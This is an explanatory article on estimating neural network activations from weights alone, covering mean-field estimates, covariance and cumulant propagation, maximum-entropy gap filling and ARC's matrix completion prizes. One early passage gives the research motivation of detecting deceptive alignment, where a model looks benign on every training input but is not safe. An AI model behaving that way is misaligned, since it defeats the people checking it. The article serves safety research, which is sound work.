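# Why partly refined estimates of neural network activations can become less accurate

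## How a network's average activation is estimated without running it

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and its average activation is the mean of that number over some population of inputs. The usual way to find this average is to run the network on many inputs and take the mean. A less common method estimates it from the network's weights alone. This method starts with a crude estimate that treats the neurons as statistically independent, then corrects for the dependence between them. These corrections usually make the estimate more accurate, but applying only some of them can make it less accurate than the crude estimate.

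### The problem, and sampling as the baseline

Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are the simplest networks for studying this. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a fixed function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers between the input and output.

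*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the mean of each output neuron in a network whose weights are fixed and known. The inputs are random, with n independent coordinates that each follow a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). The mean is taken over inputs only, so it is specific to one network. Wu and colleagues draw the weights at random, each from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, only so that they can average the squared error of their estimates over many networks.

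The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The variance of that average is 1/N of the variance of a single run, so Wu and colleagues divide every method's mean squared error by the variance of one run. On this scale, sampling with N inputs scores exactly 1/N, and a method that scores 0.001 is as accurate as averaging 1,000 samples. Each run takes on the order of n² multiplications per layer, where n is the network's width.

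Sampling is hard to beat as a general method because it works on any network and its error does not grow with depth, but it does badly on rare events. Suppose an output neuron equals 1 with some small probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean squared error of N samples is about p/N, while always estimating zero gives a squared error of p². Estimating zero is therefore more accurate once p falls below 1/N. If p is one in a million and N is ten thousand, about 99 in 100 sampling runs find no event, and the remaining run gives a frequency a hundred times too high.

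The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Wu and colleagues work, wants estimates that do not rely on sampling, in large part because samples can miss rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives the example of a loss function, the score that training drives down, with a very large penalty for a dangerous but very rare event. If the samples used in ordinary training never include the event, nothing pushes the model away from it. An estimate computed from the weights could account for the event before it ever happened. ARC also hopes to use such estimates to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model's behaviour looks benign on every training input but the model is not safe. Both uses involve trained networks, but the current methods have good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and ARC says it is a long way from training frontier models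 like this.

### The presumption of independence

Without samples, some quantities are too hard to calculate and call for a guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build everything on one such guess. If X and Y are two quantities and nothing is known about how they are related, they estimate the mean of the product by the product of the means:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

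They call this the presumption of independence, and number theorists have long used it informally. Near a large number N, about one integer in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent events, then roughly N/(ln N)² of the numbers up to N begin a pair of twin primes. This estimate can be revised, because any prime x other than 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The same reasoning gives the same initial estimate for the pair x and x + 1, but there it fails completely, because one of two consecutive numbers is always even.

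Christiano and colleagues want to formalize this way of reasoning. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a precisely specified quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess. A heuristic argument is any information the estimator can use to revise its guess, such as a list of correlations to take into account. Unlike a proof checker, which can't confirm a statement until it is given a valid proof, a heuristic estimator returns a number even with no arguments, and a new argument can undercut any earlier one.

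One of their examples is a logic circuit that outputs 1 only if k intermediate values are all 1. If each value is 1 half the time and the values appear unrelated, the estimate should be 2⁻ᵏ. If a further argument shows that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double to about 2⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

Applying the presumption of independence to a neural network gives what physicists call a mean-field estimate, which keeps each neuron's mean and variance and treats different neurons as independent. Covariance propagation, the next refinement, carries the means and all the pairwise covariances from layer to layer and treats the activations as jointly Gaussian.

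### One layer, step by step

Take a layer whose incoming activations x₁, …, xₙ have means mⱼ and covariances Cⱼₖ, where Cⱼⱼ is the variance of xⱼ. Neuron i first computes the weighted sum zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Its mean is

μᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ mⱼ

and its variance is

σᵢ² = Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ Cⱼₖ

If the incoming means and covariances are exact, so are the outgoing ones. The full covariance matrix of the weighted sums is WCWᵀ, so the variance of sum i is σᵢ² = Σⱼₖ WᵢⱼWᵢₖCⱼₖ. The mean-field estimate drops every term in which j and k differ, which leaves σᵢ² = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²Cⱼⱼ. With 256 incoming neurons, it keeps 256 terms and sets the other 65,280 to zero.

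Next comes the ReLU. Covariance propagation and the mean-field estimate both treat zᵢ as a Gaussian variable Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write Y = μ + σZ with Z a standard Gaussian. Y is positive exactly when Z > −μ/σ, which happens with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The constant μ therefore contributes μΦ(μ/σ) to the average of max(Y, 0). The part σZ contributes σ times the integral of zφ(z) from −μ/σ upwards, where φ is the Gaussian density, and that integral equals φ(μ/σ). Together,

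E[ReLU(Y)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Wu and colleagues trace formulas of this kind back at least to work by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999.

The formula also shows why covariances matter even when only the averages are needed. In a purely linear network, each layer's means could be computed from the previous layer's means alone. A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so a wider spread raises the average output even when the average input stays the same. The spread σ depends on how the incoming neurons vary together, so an error in one layer's covariances becomes an error in the next layer's means.

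Estimating the next layer also requires the variances and covariances after the ReLU. The variance is E[ReLU(Y)²] minus the square of the mean, and a similar integral gives E[ReLU(Y)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ). For a neuron with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.399 and the variance is 0.341. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance of two different neurons is given exactly by an infinite series in powers of their covariance before the ReLU. Wu and colleagues keep only the first term, which multiplies the old covariance by Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ), the product of the probabilities that each neuron is active. This is reasonable in wide networks because the covariance between two different neurons is typically of size 1/√n, and its higher powers are smaller still.

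The remaining approximation is the Gaussian assumption. It is exactly true in the first hidden layer, since a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so the method makes no error on a network with a single hidden layer. From the second hidden layer on, the sums run over ReLU outputs, which are skewed and depend on one another because they all come from the same inputs. If the layer is wide and the weights are random, the central limit theorem still makes each sum close to Gaussian, but not exactly Gaussian.

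### Cumulants and the order K

Means and covariances are the first two members of a family of statistics called cumulants. The cumulant κ of a group of variables measures the part of their joint behaviour that smaller groups do not already explain. Its definition runs through the partition formula: the mean of a product equals a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into groups, with each term the product of the groups' cumulants. A single variable has κ(X) = E[X]. Two variables can stay together or split, so

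E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)

which makes κ(X, Y) the ordinary covariance. Setting it to zero gives back the presumption of independence. Three variables divide in five ways:

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

Every other term in this equation involves at most two variables, so the equation can be solved for κ(X, Y, Z). For example, suppose X and Y are the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as +1 or −1, and Z is their product XY. Each of the three variables has mean zero, and any two of them are independent, so all the means and covariances are zero. But XYZ always equals 1, so E[XYZ] is 1, and all of it comes from κ(X, Y, Z). An estimate that used only means and covariances would give E[XYZ] as zero.

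Gaussian variables have no cumulants beyond the second order, so treating activations as jointly Gaussian means setting all their higher cumulants to zero. Christiano and colleagues propose this as the natural extension of the presumption of independence, since it assumes there is no three-way interaction unless someone has noticed one. They offer it as better than nothing but say they do not believe it is the right guess.

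The general method, cumulant propagation, carries cumulants of up to K variables from layer to layer and sets nearly all higher-order ones to zero, where K is the cumulant order of the estimate. At K = 1 it tracks only means. K = 2 adds variances and covariances, which gives covariance propagation, and K = 3 adds the cumulants of triples. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The running time of the basic method grows like nᴷ⁺¹, where n is the layer width, so raising K by one multiplies the work by roughly n.

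The two papers use the term "mean propagation" differently. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues used it for a procedure that tracks only means. This is very crude. If z is a standard Gaussian, the procedure estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true value is 1. Wu and colleagues use the same name for their K = 1 version, which also tracks the layer's total variance as a single number and divides it equally among the neurons before applying the next weight matrix. At every odd K they add one such number for order K + 1. The mean-field estimate is slightly finer than their K = 1 version because it keeps a separate variance for each neuron. Wu and colleagues note that this would lower the error, and they use the single number only for consistency with their general scheme.

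### A correction that works

Ordinarily, a correction makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose a neuron receives two standard Gaussian inputs, u and v, each with weight 1, and applies the ReLU to their sum, s = u + v. Suppose also that u and v are the same variable, as could happen if two neurons in the layer below had identical weights and no nonlinearity.

Under the presumption of independence, s has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Its mean is zero, so the ReLU formula reduces to σφ(0) = σ/√(2π), and with σ = √2 the estimated average output is 0.564. But u and v have covariance 1, which counts twice in the variance, once for the pair (u, v) and once for (v, u). Including it raises the variance to 4. With σ = 2 the estimate becomes 0.798, which is exact because s = 2u is Gaussian with variance 4. The estimate that assumed independence was about 29 percent too low.

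Assuming independence also gives the wrong average when u and v are only partly correlated. If they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the true average is √((1 + ρ)/π), which falls to zero at ρ = −1, where the two inputs cancel. The estimate that assumes independence stays at 0.564 whatever the correlation, while including the covariance gives the correct average for every ρ.

With two inputs there is only one covariance to include. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, and including only some of their covariances can leave the estimate less accurate than including none, even if each one is correct. Christiano and colleagues warn that no estimator, however good, will improve with every addition. They give the example of a sum A + B + C in which each term is either +1 or −1 and the default estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true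 sum is −1, so a valid proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

That example depends on bad luck, which should average out over many neurons and networks. But in narrow, deep random networks, Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error over all output neurons and several networks can increase with K. An estimate can thus use more facts about a network, each calculated correctly, and still be less accurate than one that treats all neurons as independent. The question is why this happens and how to tell in advance which corrections will cause it.

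## Adding the correlations of some neuron pairs and not others

Covariance propagation tracks the covariance of every pair of values in a network, although many pairs contribute almost nothing. Christiano and colleagues describe a version that takes less computation, sparse covariance propagation, in which a heuristic argument is a list of pairs. The estimator applies the usual update rules to the pairs on the list and uses zero for any other covariance the rules require. Given two lists, it uses every pair that appears in either one. A list that pairs each neuron only with itself contains just the variances and gives the mean-field estimate, while a list of all pairs gives full covariance propagation.

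Omitting a single pair from the list can change the estimate substantially. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians. The product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) has a true mean of 1, because both factors contain z₂. The estimator computes this mean as the product of the factors' means, 0 × 1, plus their covariance. Computing that covariance requires the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₂, so the list must include both pairs. If either is missing, the estimate stays at 0.

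Including only some pairs saves computation in wide layers. Suppose one layer computes m weighted sums y = Az of independent Gaussian inputs, and the next computes x = By. The variance of each output is a sum over all pairs of the y's, and each covariance is a sum of m products, so the variance has m³ terms. A list of about m pairs covers roughly m² of these terms, and the estimator can handle all m outputs in about m² steps. Including every pair takes about m³ steps with ordinary matrix multiplication. For m = 256, the list takes about 66 thousand steps and the full calculation about 17 million, ignoring constant factors.

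Whether m pairs are enough depends on the weights. Christiano and colleagues give a favourable case in which each row of A is a small random rotation of the row before it. The covariances then shrink exponentially with the distance between rows, so a list of nearby pairs captures almost all of the covariance.

### A correct covariance that spoils an exact estimate

Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs, s = a + b + c, and applies the ReLU. The inputs are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Inputs b and c are independent, and a is 0.7b − 0.7c plus independent noise of variance 0.02. The covariance of a and b is therefore 0.7, and the covariance of a and c is −0.7.

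The variance of s is the sum of the three variances plus twice each covariance:

3 + 2(0.7) + 2(−0.7) + 2(0) = 3

The two nonzero covariances cancel, so the mean-field estimate, which ignores both, is exact. It gives an average ReLU output of √3/√(2π), or about 0.691.

If the estimator's list contains only the pair (a, b), it computes that covariance correctly, adds 1.4 to the variance and gets 4.4. The estimated average output rises to 0.837, which is 21 percent too high. A list containing only (a, c) gives a variance of 1.6 and an average output of 0.505, which is 27 percent too low. Listing both pairs restores the exact answer.

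Neither list contains a mistake, and the results look plausible. A variance of 4.4 is possible for three inputs with variance 1, so the error can't be detected from the correlation between a and b alone.

### When one more term helps

The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. Let R be the truth minus the current estimate. Adding a term t leaves an error of R − t, so the squared error changes by

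(R − t)² − R² = t(t − 2R)

This is negative exactly when t has the same sign as R and is less than twice its size. Adding a term therefore reduces the error only if it moves the estimate towards the true value and any overshoot is smaller than the original error. In the example above, R is 0, so adding any single nonzero covariance makes the estimate worse.

Nobody who needs an estimate knows R, but it may be possible to say how the omitted terms behave on average. R is the sum of everything the estimate leaves out. Write it as t + U, where U is the sum of the omitted terms other than t. The squared error is (t + U)² before adding t and U² afterwards, so on average adding t lowers the mean squared error by

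E[t²] + 2E[tU]

If the terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated, E[tU] is zero, and adding t lowers the mean squared error by E[t²] however many terms are still missing. The mean squared error rises only if E[tU] is below −E[t²]/2, meaning that the remaining terms tend to cancel more than half of t.

New information can make an estimate worse in a single case even if it improves the estimate on average. Suppose we estimate the sum A + B + C of three random signs. Learning that A = 1 moves the estimate from 0 to 1. The four combinations of B and C are equally likely, so the true sum is 3, 1, 1 or −1. The error falls from 3 to 2 in one case, falls from 1 to 0 in two cases, and rises from 1 to 2 in the last. Learning A therefore makes the estimate worse one time in four, but the mean squared error falls from 3 to 2.

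If C instead always equals −A, the true sum is B. The default estimate of 0 then has a mean squared error of 1. Adding the correct value of A to the estimate raises the error to 2, because the estimate still leaves out C, which cancels A.

Because of cases like the first, Christiano and colleagues leave monotonic improvement, the requirement that no argument should increase the error, off their list of desired properties. Chance increases in error like that one average out, but increases caused by adding only some of a set of terms that systematically cancel do not.

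Which of the two applies in a neural network depends on the next layer's weights. Keep the same three inputs a, b and c, and let four neurons combine them with weights of +1 or −1:

| Weights on a, b, c | True variance | Mean-field estimate | Estimate with the (a, b) covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

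Adding the covariance of a and b makes the estimate worse for two of the neurons and better for the other two. The mean squared error over all four falls from 3.92 to 1.96, so a researcher who looked only at the average would not see that two of the estimates got worse.

If the weights are independent with mean zero, adding any correctly computed covariance lowers the mean squared error of the next layer's variances, averaged over the weights, as long as the pairs were chosen without looking at those weights. In a neuron with weights W₁, …, Wₙ, the pair (j, k) contributes 2WⱼWₖCⱼₖ to the variance. In the product of two different pairs' contributions, at least one weight appears exactly once, so the product averages to zero. The cross terms between pairs in the squared error therefore also average to zero, and adding a pair's covariance removes that pair's own share of the error.

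The absolute values of the terms still add up to much more than the terms themselves. Wu and colleagues give 1/√n as the typical order of the covariances in wide random networks. Each covariance is multiplied by a product WⱼWₖ of order 1/n, and there are about n² terms. Their sum would be of order √n if they all had the same sign, but it is of order 1/√n because their signs are random. At width 256 those orders of magnitude are 16 and 1/16, so almost everything cancels. A list that happened to favour terms of one sign could make the estimated variance very inaccurate, and someone who wanted the estimate to be wrong could pick such a list on purpose.

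This average-case guarantee for random weights does not extend to trained networks. Training adjusts consecutive layers together, so the signs of the weights in one layer may well depend on the covariances in the layer before. How much this matters has to be determined by experiment.

### Errors that the estimator could have predicted

In *A + B + C* with independent signs, the estimator could not have predicted that learning A would make its estimate worse. When C is always −A, someone who knew this would not have changed the estimate after learning A. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, turn this difference into a requirement called the principle of unpredictable errors, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

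The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the sum is 78. The first proof moved the estimate slightly further from the truth, but the principle allows this because, before seeing the proof, the estimator's best guess of its revised estimate was 90.

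One of their formal versions of the principle is called error orthogonality. Roughly, the error of an estimate should be uncorrelated with every estimate the same procedure would make from the same arguments or fewer. If they were correlated, adding some multiple of one of those other estimates would give a better answer. By the same reasoning, the multiple of a term t that minimizes the mean squared error is E[Rt]/E[t²], where R is the true value minus the estimate before t is added. This is 1 for independent terms, so the estimator should add t in full, and 0 in the example where C is always −A, so the estimator should ignore A. Adding t in full increases the mean squared error whenever the best multiple is below one half.

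Christiano and colleagues ran into a predictable error of this sort when estimating the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles in a graph. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. The naive estimate raises the average edge weight to the power n (the number of vertices) and multiplies by the (n − 1)! possible cycles. Since a cycle leaves each vertex exactly once, a better estimate uses each vertex's own average outgoing weight. A third uses the average incoming weights. They combined the last two by multiplying the corrections together, as if the two were independent. On graphs with power-law weights, where a few edges account for most of the total weight, the combined estimate was much worse than the naive one.

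For example, if a graph has ten vertices and every edge has a weight of 1 except one with a weight of 100, the true total is 12 × 9!. The average edge weight is 2.1, so the naive estimate is 2.1¹⁰ × 9!, which is about 139 times too high. Correcting for the outgoing weights alone gives exactly the right answer, and so does correcting for the incoming weights alone. Each correction divides the estimate by the same factor of about 139, so making both gives a result about 139 times too low.

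Both corrections respond to the same heavy edge, so applying both corrects for it twice. Christiano and colleagues fixed this by accounting for the overlap. They imagine drawing n edges at random in proportion to their weights. If the same heavy edge is drawn twice, the draw can't have one outgoing edge per vertex or one incoming edge per vertex, so the two conditions tend to fail together. Using a heuristic estimate of how often an edge repeats, they got a combined estimate that was typically much better than either one-sided estimate.

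### Covariances that no distribution can have

Covariances are tied to one another in a similar way, and the ties are strict enough that some lists lead to impossible results. Christiano and colleagues consider three variables X, Y and Z with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, and the covariance of X and Z is not on the list. The estimator wants the variance of X − 2Y + Z:

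1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z)

Sparse covariance propagation sets the last term to zero and gets −1.2. A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative.

The error comes from setting the covariance of X and Z to zero. X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they must also be correlated with each other. We can write X = 0.9Y + X′ and Z = 0.9Y + Z′, where X′ and Z′ are uncorrelated with Y and each have variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The covariance of X and Z is then 0.81 plus the covariance of X′ and Z′, which lies between −0.19 and 0.19. So Cov(X, Z) must lie between 0.62 and 1, and the true variance of X − 2Y + Z is between 0.04 and 0.80. Filling in zero therefore makes the estimate at least 1.24 too low, which can be calculated from the correlations already on the estimator's list.

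A set of covariances is realizable if some probability distribution has them. A full covariance matrix is realizable exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that every weighted sum of the variables has a variance of at least zero. In the minimal example with a, b and c, each partial list was realizable and the estimate was merely inaccurate. Here the partial list is also realizable, but it stops being realizable when the missing covariance is set to zero.

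The consequences for the ReLU formula, with the mean of the sum at 0, are as follows:

| Covariances used | Variance of X − 2Y + Z | Average ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean-field) | 6 | 0.977 |
| XY only | 2.4 | 0.618 |
| XY and YZ, with XZ set to 0 | −1.2 | undefined |
| XY and YZ, with XZ set to 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.259 |
| XY and YZ, with XZ anywhere from 0.62 to 1 | 0.04 to 0.80 | 0.080 to 0.357 |

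The estimate of −1.2 is much closer to the true variance than the mean-field estimate of 6. It is at most 2.0 away, while the mean-field estimate is at least 5.2 away. But the ReLU formula needs a standard deviation, and a negative variance has none, so adding the second covariance leaves the estimator unable to continue to the next layer.

Christiano and colleagues reject the obvious fix of replacing any negative variance with zero, for several reasons. Zero is the most extreme value still possible, and choosing it amounts to assuming that the unseen terms exactly cancel the seen ones. It also discards all the information that went into the calculation. A simple version of the fix breaks linearity, because the estimates for the separate terms still add up to −1.2 while the estimate for their sum is 0. Ignoring the covariances that cause the problem would also avoid negative values, but Christiano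 and colleagues see no principled place to stop once an estimator starts ignoring relevant facts.

### Filling the gaps with the maximum-entropy guess

A better repair is to fill the gap with a value that fits the known ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest taking the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that match the list. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds as little as possible to what the list already says. For three variables it gives

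Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y)

which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 here. The variance of X − 2Y + Z becomes 0.42, roughly the middle of the possible range. Because the filled-in covariances belong to an actual distribution, the average of the square of any polynomial in X, Y and Z can no longer come out negative.

The formula still relies on the presumption of independence, but it treats X and Z as independent only once Y is known. This is the same as setting the covariance of the leftover parts X′ and Z′ to zero. Christiano and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao's verbal form of this rule, that if events have some obvious correlation but no further ones are suspected, they should be treated as independent relative to whatever causes the correlation.

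Maximum entropy ensures that the answer is possible, but not that it is accurate. In the earlier example, s = a + b + c, if the list contains only the covariance of a and b, the maximum-entropy guess for each of the other two is zero, and the estimated variance is again 4.4 instead of 3. If the list contains both nonzero covariances, the guess for the covariance of b and c is 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49. That gives a variance of 2.02, whereas filling in zero would have been exactly right. The true inputs in that example are unusual, because a covariance of 0 for b and c is close to the upper end of its possible range, which runs from −1 to 0.02. Maximum entropy therefore improves the default guess, but missing terms can still cancel known ones.

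The gap between filling in the missing covariances with zeros and filling them in by maximum entropy grows with the number of variables. Christiano and colleagues take five variables in a row, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours, and list only the neighbouring pairs. With zeros for the other pairs, the estimated variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is 5 − 8(0.9) = −2.2. Under maximum entropy, variables k places apart have covariance 0.9ᵏ, and the estimate is 1.06. With a hundred variables and the same alternating signs, the mean-field estimate is 100, the zero-filled estimate is −78.2 and the maximum-entropy estimate is about 5.8. Any neighbouring covariance above 0.5 makes the zero-filled covariances unrealizable once the chain is long enough.

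For a chain, the maximum-entropy estimate also takes little computation, because the estimator never has to write down the missing covariances. It moves along the chain and keeps two numbers: V, the variance of the sum so far, and c, the covariance of that sum with the latest variable. The next variable, with weight α, has covariance 0.9c with the sum, so V increases by 2α(0.9c) + α² and c becomes 0.9c + α. In the example with five variables, V and c both start at 1, and V then goes to 0.2, 1.02, 0.382 and finally 1.056. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of variables. Christiano and colleagues report that the same is true whenever the listed pairs form a tree, meaning that the links between variables contain no loops.

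### The cost of a realizable estimate

For lists of pairs that contain loops, they knew of no comparably fast method. One can always track every covariance, or spend about n² steps finding the maximum-entropy distribution, but either option loses much of the speed advantage of a short list. The same problem is much harder to fix with higher cumulants.

*Prizes for matrix completion problems* (Alignment Research Center, 2023) offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems that capture the difficulty. Both start with m known entries of an n × n symmetric matrix, including its diagonal. The first problem is to decide whether the other entries can be chosen to make the matrix positive semidefinite. In the second, the known entries come from AAᵀ for a given A, so a positive semidefinite completion exists, and the problem is to find one. The algorithm should take about nm steps, up to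 logarithmic factors, which is roughly the number needed to compute the m entries of AAᵀ. A solution would therefore have made it possible to compute a realizable estimate in almost the same time as an unrealizable one.

Even with no limit on running time, the exact form of the first problem is not well understood. Laurent (2000), in *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems*, noted that nobody knew whether it belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. ARC asked only for an approximate version, in which an algorithm could accept a matrix with eigenvalues as low as −ε, for a small constant ε, as long as the algorithm's running time grew only logarithmically as ε shrank.

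No one fully solved either problem. In *Matrix completion prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced three partial prizes of $500 each and concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. ARC guessed that there might be an algorithm with running time polynomial in 1/ε, but expected even that to be challenging.

Angell then found such algorithms in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024). Angell rewrote both problems as semidefinite programs, a standard kind of optimization over positive semidefinite matrices, and solved them with a method that never stores the full matrix. For the first problem, the running time is the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. Ten times the precision therefore multiplies the running time by between 10 and about 32, whereas with logarithmic dependence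 it would add only a little. For the second problem, the method always returns a positive semidefinite matrix, and ε controls how closely it matches the known entries. This solves the realizability problem at moderate precision. But the matrix need not be the maximum-entropy one, so its values for the missing covariances could be rather arbitrary.

The principle of unpredictable errors has similar limits. Christiano and colleagues applied it to estimating the expected product of jointly Gaussian variables. They looked for an estimator whose errors, averaged over many such problems, are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. They conjecture that allowing nonlinear estimators would not make the problem easier. Approximate versions are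 tractable under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded by weakening its goal. It had hoped for an estimator whose variance estimates would be non-negative for every weighted sum at once. According to the results post, its researchers no longer expect a natural estimator to have this property, partly because of a theorem by Eric Neyman. The theorem shows that no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also respect every proof that a quantity is non-negative for all inputs, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

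Under the weaker requirement, the estimator must return a non-negative variance for a weighted sum only after it receives a proof about that sum. Until then, its implied covariance matrix may give that sum a negative variance. The input to each neuron in the next layer is one such sum, so a layer of 256 neurons may need up to 256 more proofs before the ReLU formula applies to all of them.

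## Raising the cumulant order in random ReLU networks

Tracking every pair of neurons avoids the impossible covariances that a short list of pairs can produce, but it misses joint behavior among three or more neurons. Raising the cumulant order K seems safer than adding pairs from a list, because each new order includes every group of that size at once. Wu and colleagues tested this on random ReLU networks of many widths and depths.

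### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the Gaussian input, which are all zero except that each coordinate has variance 1. It then alternates between two steps.

The step through a weight matrix is exact. Cumulants are linear in each of their variables, so if z = Wx, the third-order cumulants are

κ(z₁, z₂, z₃) = Σᵢⱼₖ W₁ᵢ W₂ⱼ W₃ₖ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ)

and the other orders follow the same pattern. Applying the weight matrix to one index at a time takes about nʳ⁺¹ operations for cumulants of order r.

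The algorithm approximates the ReLU step with a Hermite expansion, which writes a function of z as a sum of polynomials suited to a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as z. The k-th coefficient is the average k-th derivative of the function under that Gaussian. For the ReLU, the first coefficient is a = Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the neuron is active. The second is b = φ(μ/σ)/σ, the probability density of z at the kink.

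Each cumulant after the ReLU is an infinite sum of products of these coefficients with the cumulants before it. For three different neurons, the largest terms are

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) ≈ a₁a₂a₃ κ(z₁, z₂, z₃) + b₁a₂a₃ C₁₂C₁₃ + a₁b₂a₃ C₁₂C₂₃ + a₁a₂b₃ C₁₃C₂₃

where C₁₂ is the covariance of z₁ and z₂. The last three terms contain only covariances, so a ReLU layer creates three-way cumulants even when its inputs are exactly Gaussian. Covariance propagation (K = 2) discards them at every layer. At K = 3 the algorithm keeps them and passes them on. For any K, it keeps the terms that a rule based on their expected size marks as large enough to matter, and after the final weight matrix it returns the means.

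Because the amount of computation grows so quickly with K, Wu and colleagues also wrote a "factorized" version for K of 3 or more that never builds the full table of K-way cumulants. At K = 3, it stores three matrices whose products add up to the table, and it multiplies those matrices by the weights. This gives the same answer with about n times less computation. However, the matrices gain 6n columns at each layer, so the computation grows with the square of the depth.

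The table gives approximate operation counts for a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, calculated from the two largest terms in their formulas. The last column divides the smaller count by the number of operations in one run of the network, assuming two per weight.

| K | Basic version | Factorized version | Network runs at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | same | 2 |
| 2 | 480 million | same | 700 |
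| 3 | 57 billion | 11 billion | 16,000 |
| 4 | 9.3 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 3 million |

The last column gives the variance-normalized error that each estimate must stay below to justify its computation. At K = 4, this threshold is about one in 3 million.

### Why a neuron's covariance with itself needs separate treatment

An obvious version of this algorithm would cut off every infinite sum at the same point. Wu and colleagues found that this leaves an error that doesn't shrink however wide the network is. The reason is already visible at K = 2, in the series for the covariance of two neurons after the ReLU:

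Cov(x₁, x₂) = a₁a₂C₁₂ + ½ b₁b₂C₁₂² + …

At width 256, two different neurons with mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU typically have a covariance of about 1/16. In the series for their covariance after the ReLU, the first term is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so keeping only the first term gives an error of about 2 percent. At four times the width, the error is about 1 percent.

The same formula gives a neuron's variance when both neurons are the same. C₁₂ is then 1 at any width, so its powers are all 1 too. The first term is 0.25, the first two add up to 0.330, and the true variance is 0.341. Keeping only the first term underestimates the variance by 27 percent.

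This error has the same sign for every neuron, so adding neurons to the layer doesn't average it out. The estimated variance of the next layer's weighted sums is about 27 percent too low, and for a sum with mean 0, the estimated average ReLU output is about 14 percent too low.

The repair is to treat a power of an activation as a function in its own right. For the variance, this means using the exact Gaussian formula for E[x₁²] instead of the series. For triples in which one neuron appears twice, the corresponding identity is

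κ(x₁, x₁, x₂) = Cov(x₁², x₂) − 2E[x₁] Cov(x₁, x₂)

Here x₁² has its own Hermite expansion in z₁, so Cov(x₁², x₂) can be expanded in powers of the small covariance C₁₂, and truncating the expansion is safe again. Wu and colleagues call cumulants of powers, such as Cov(x₁², x₂), power cumulants.

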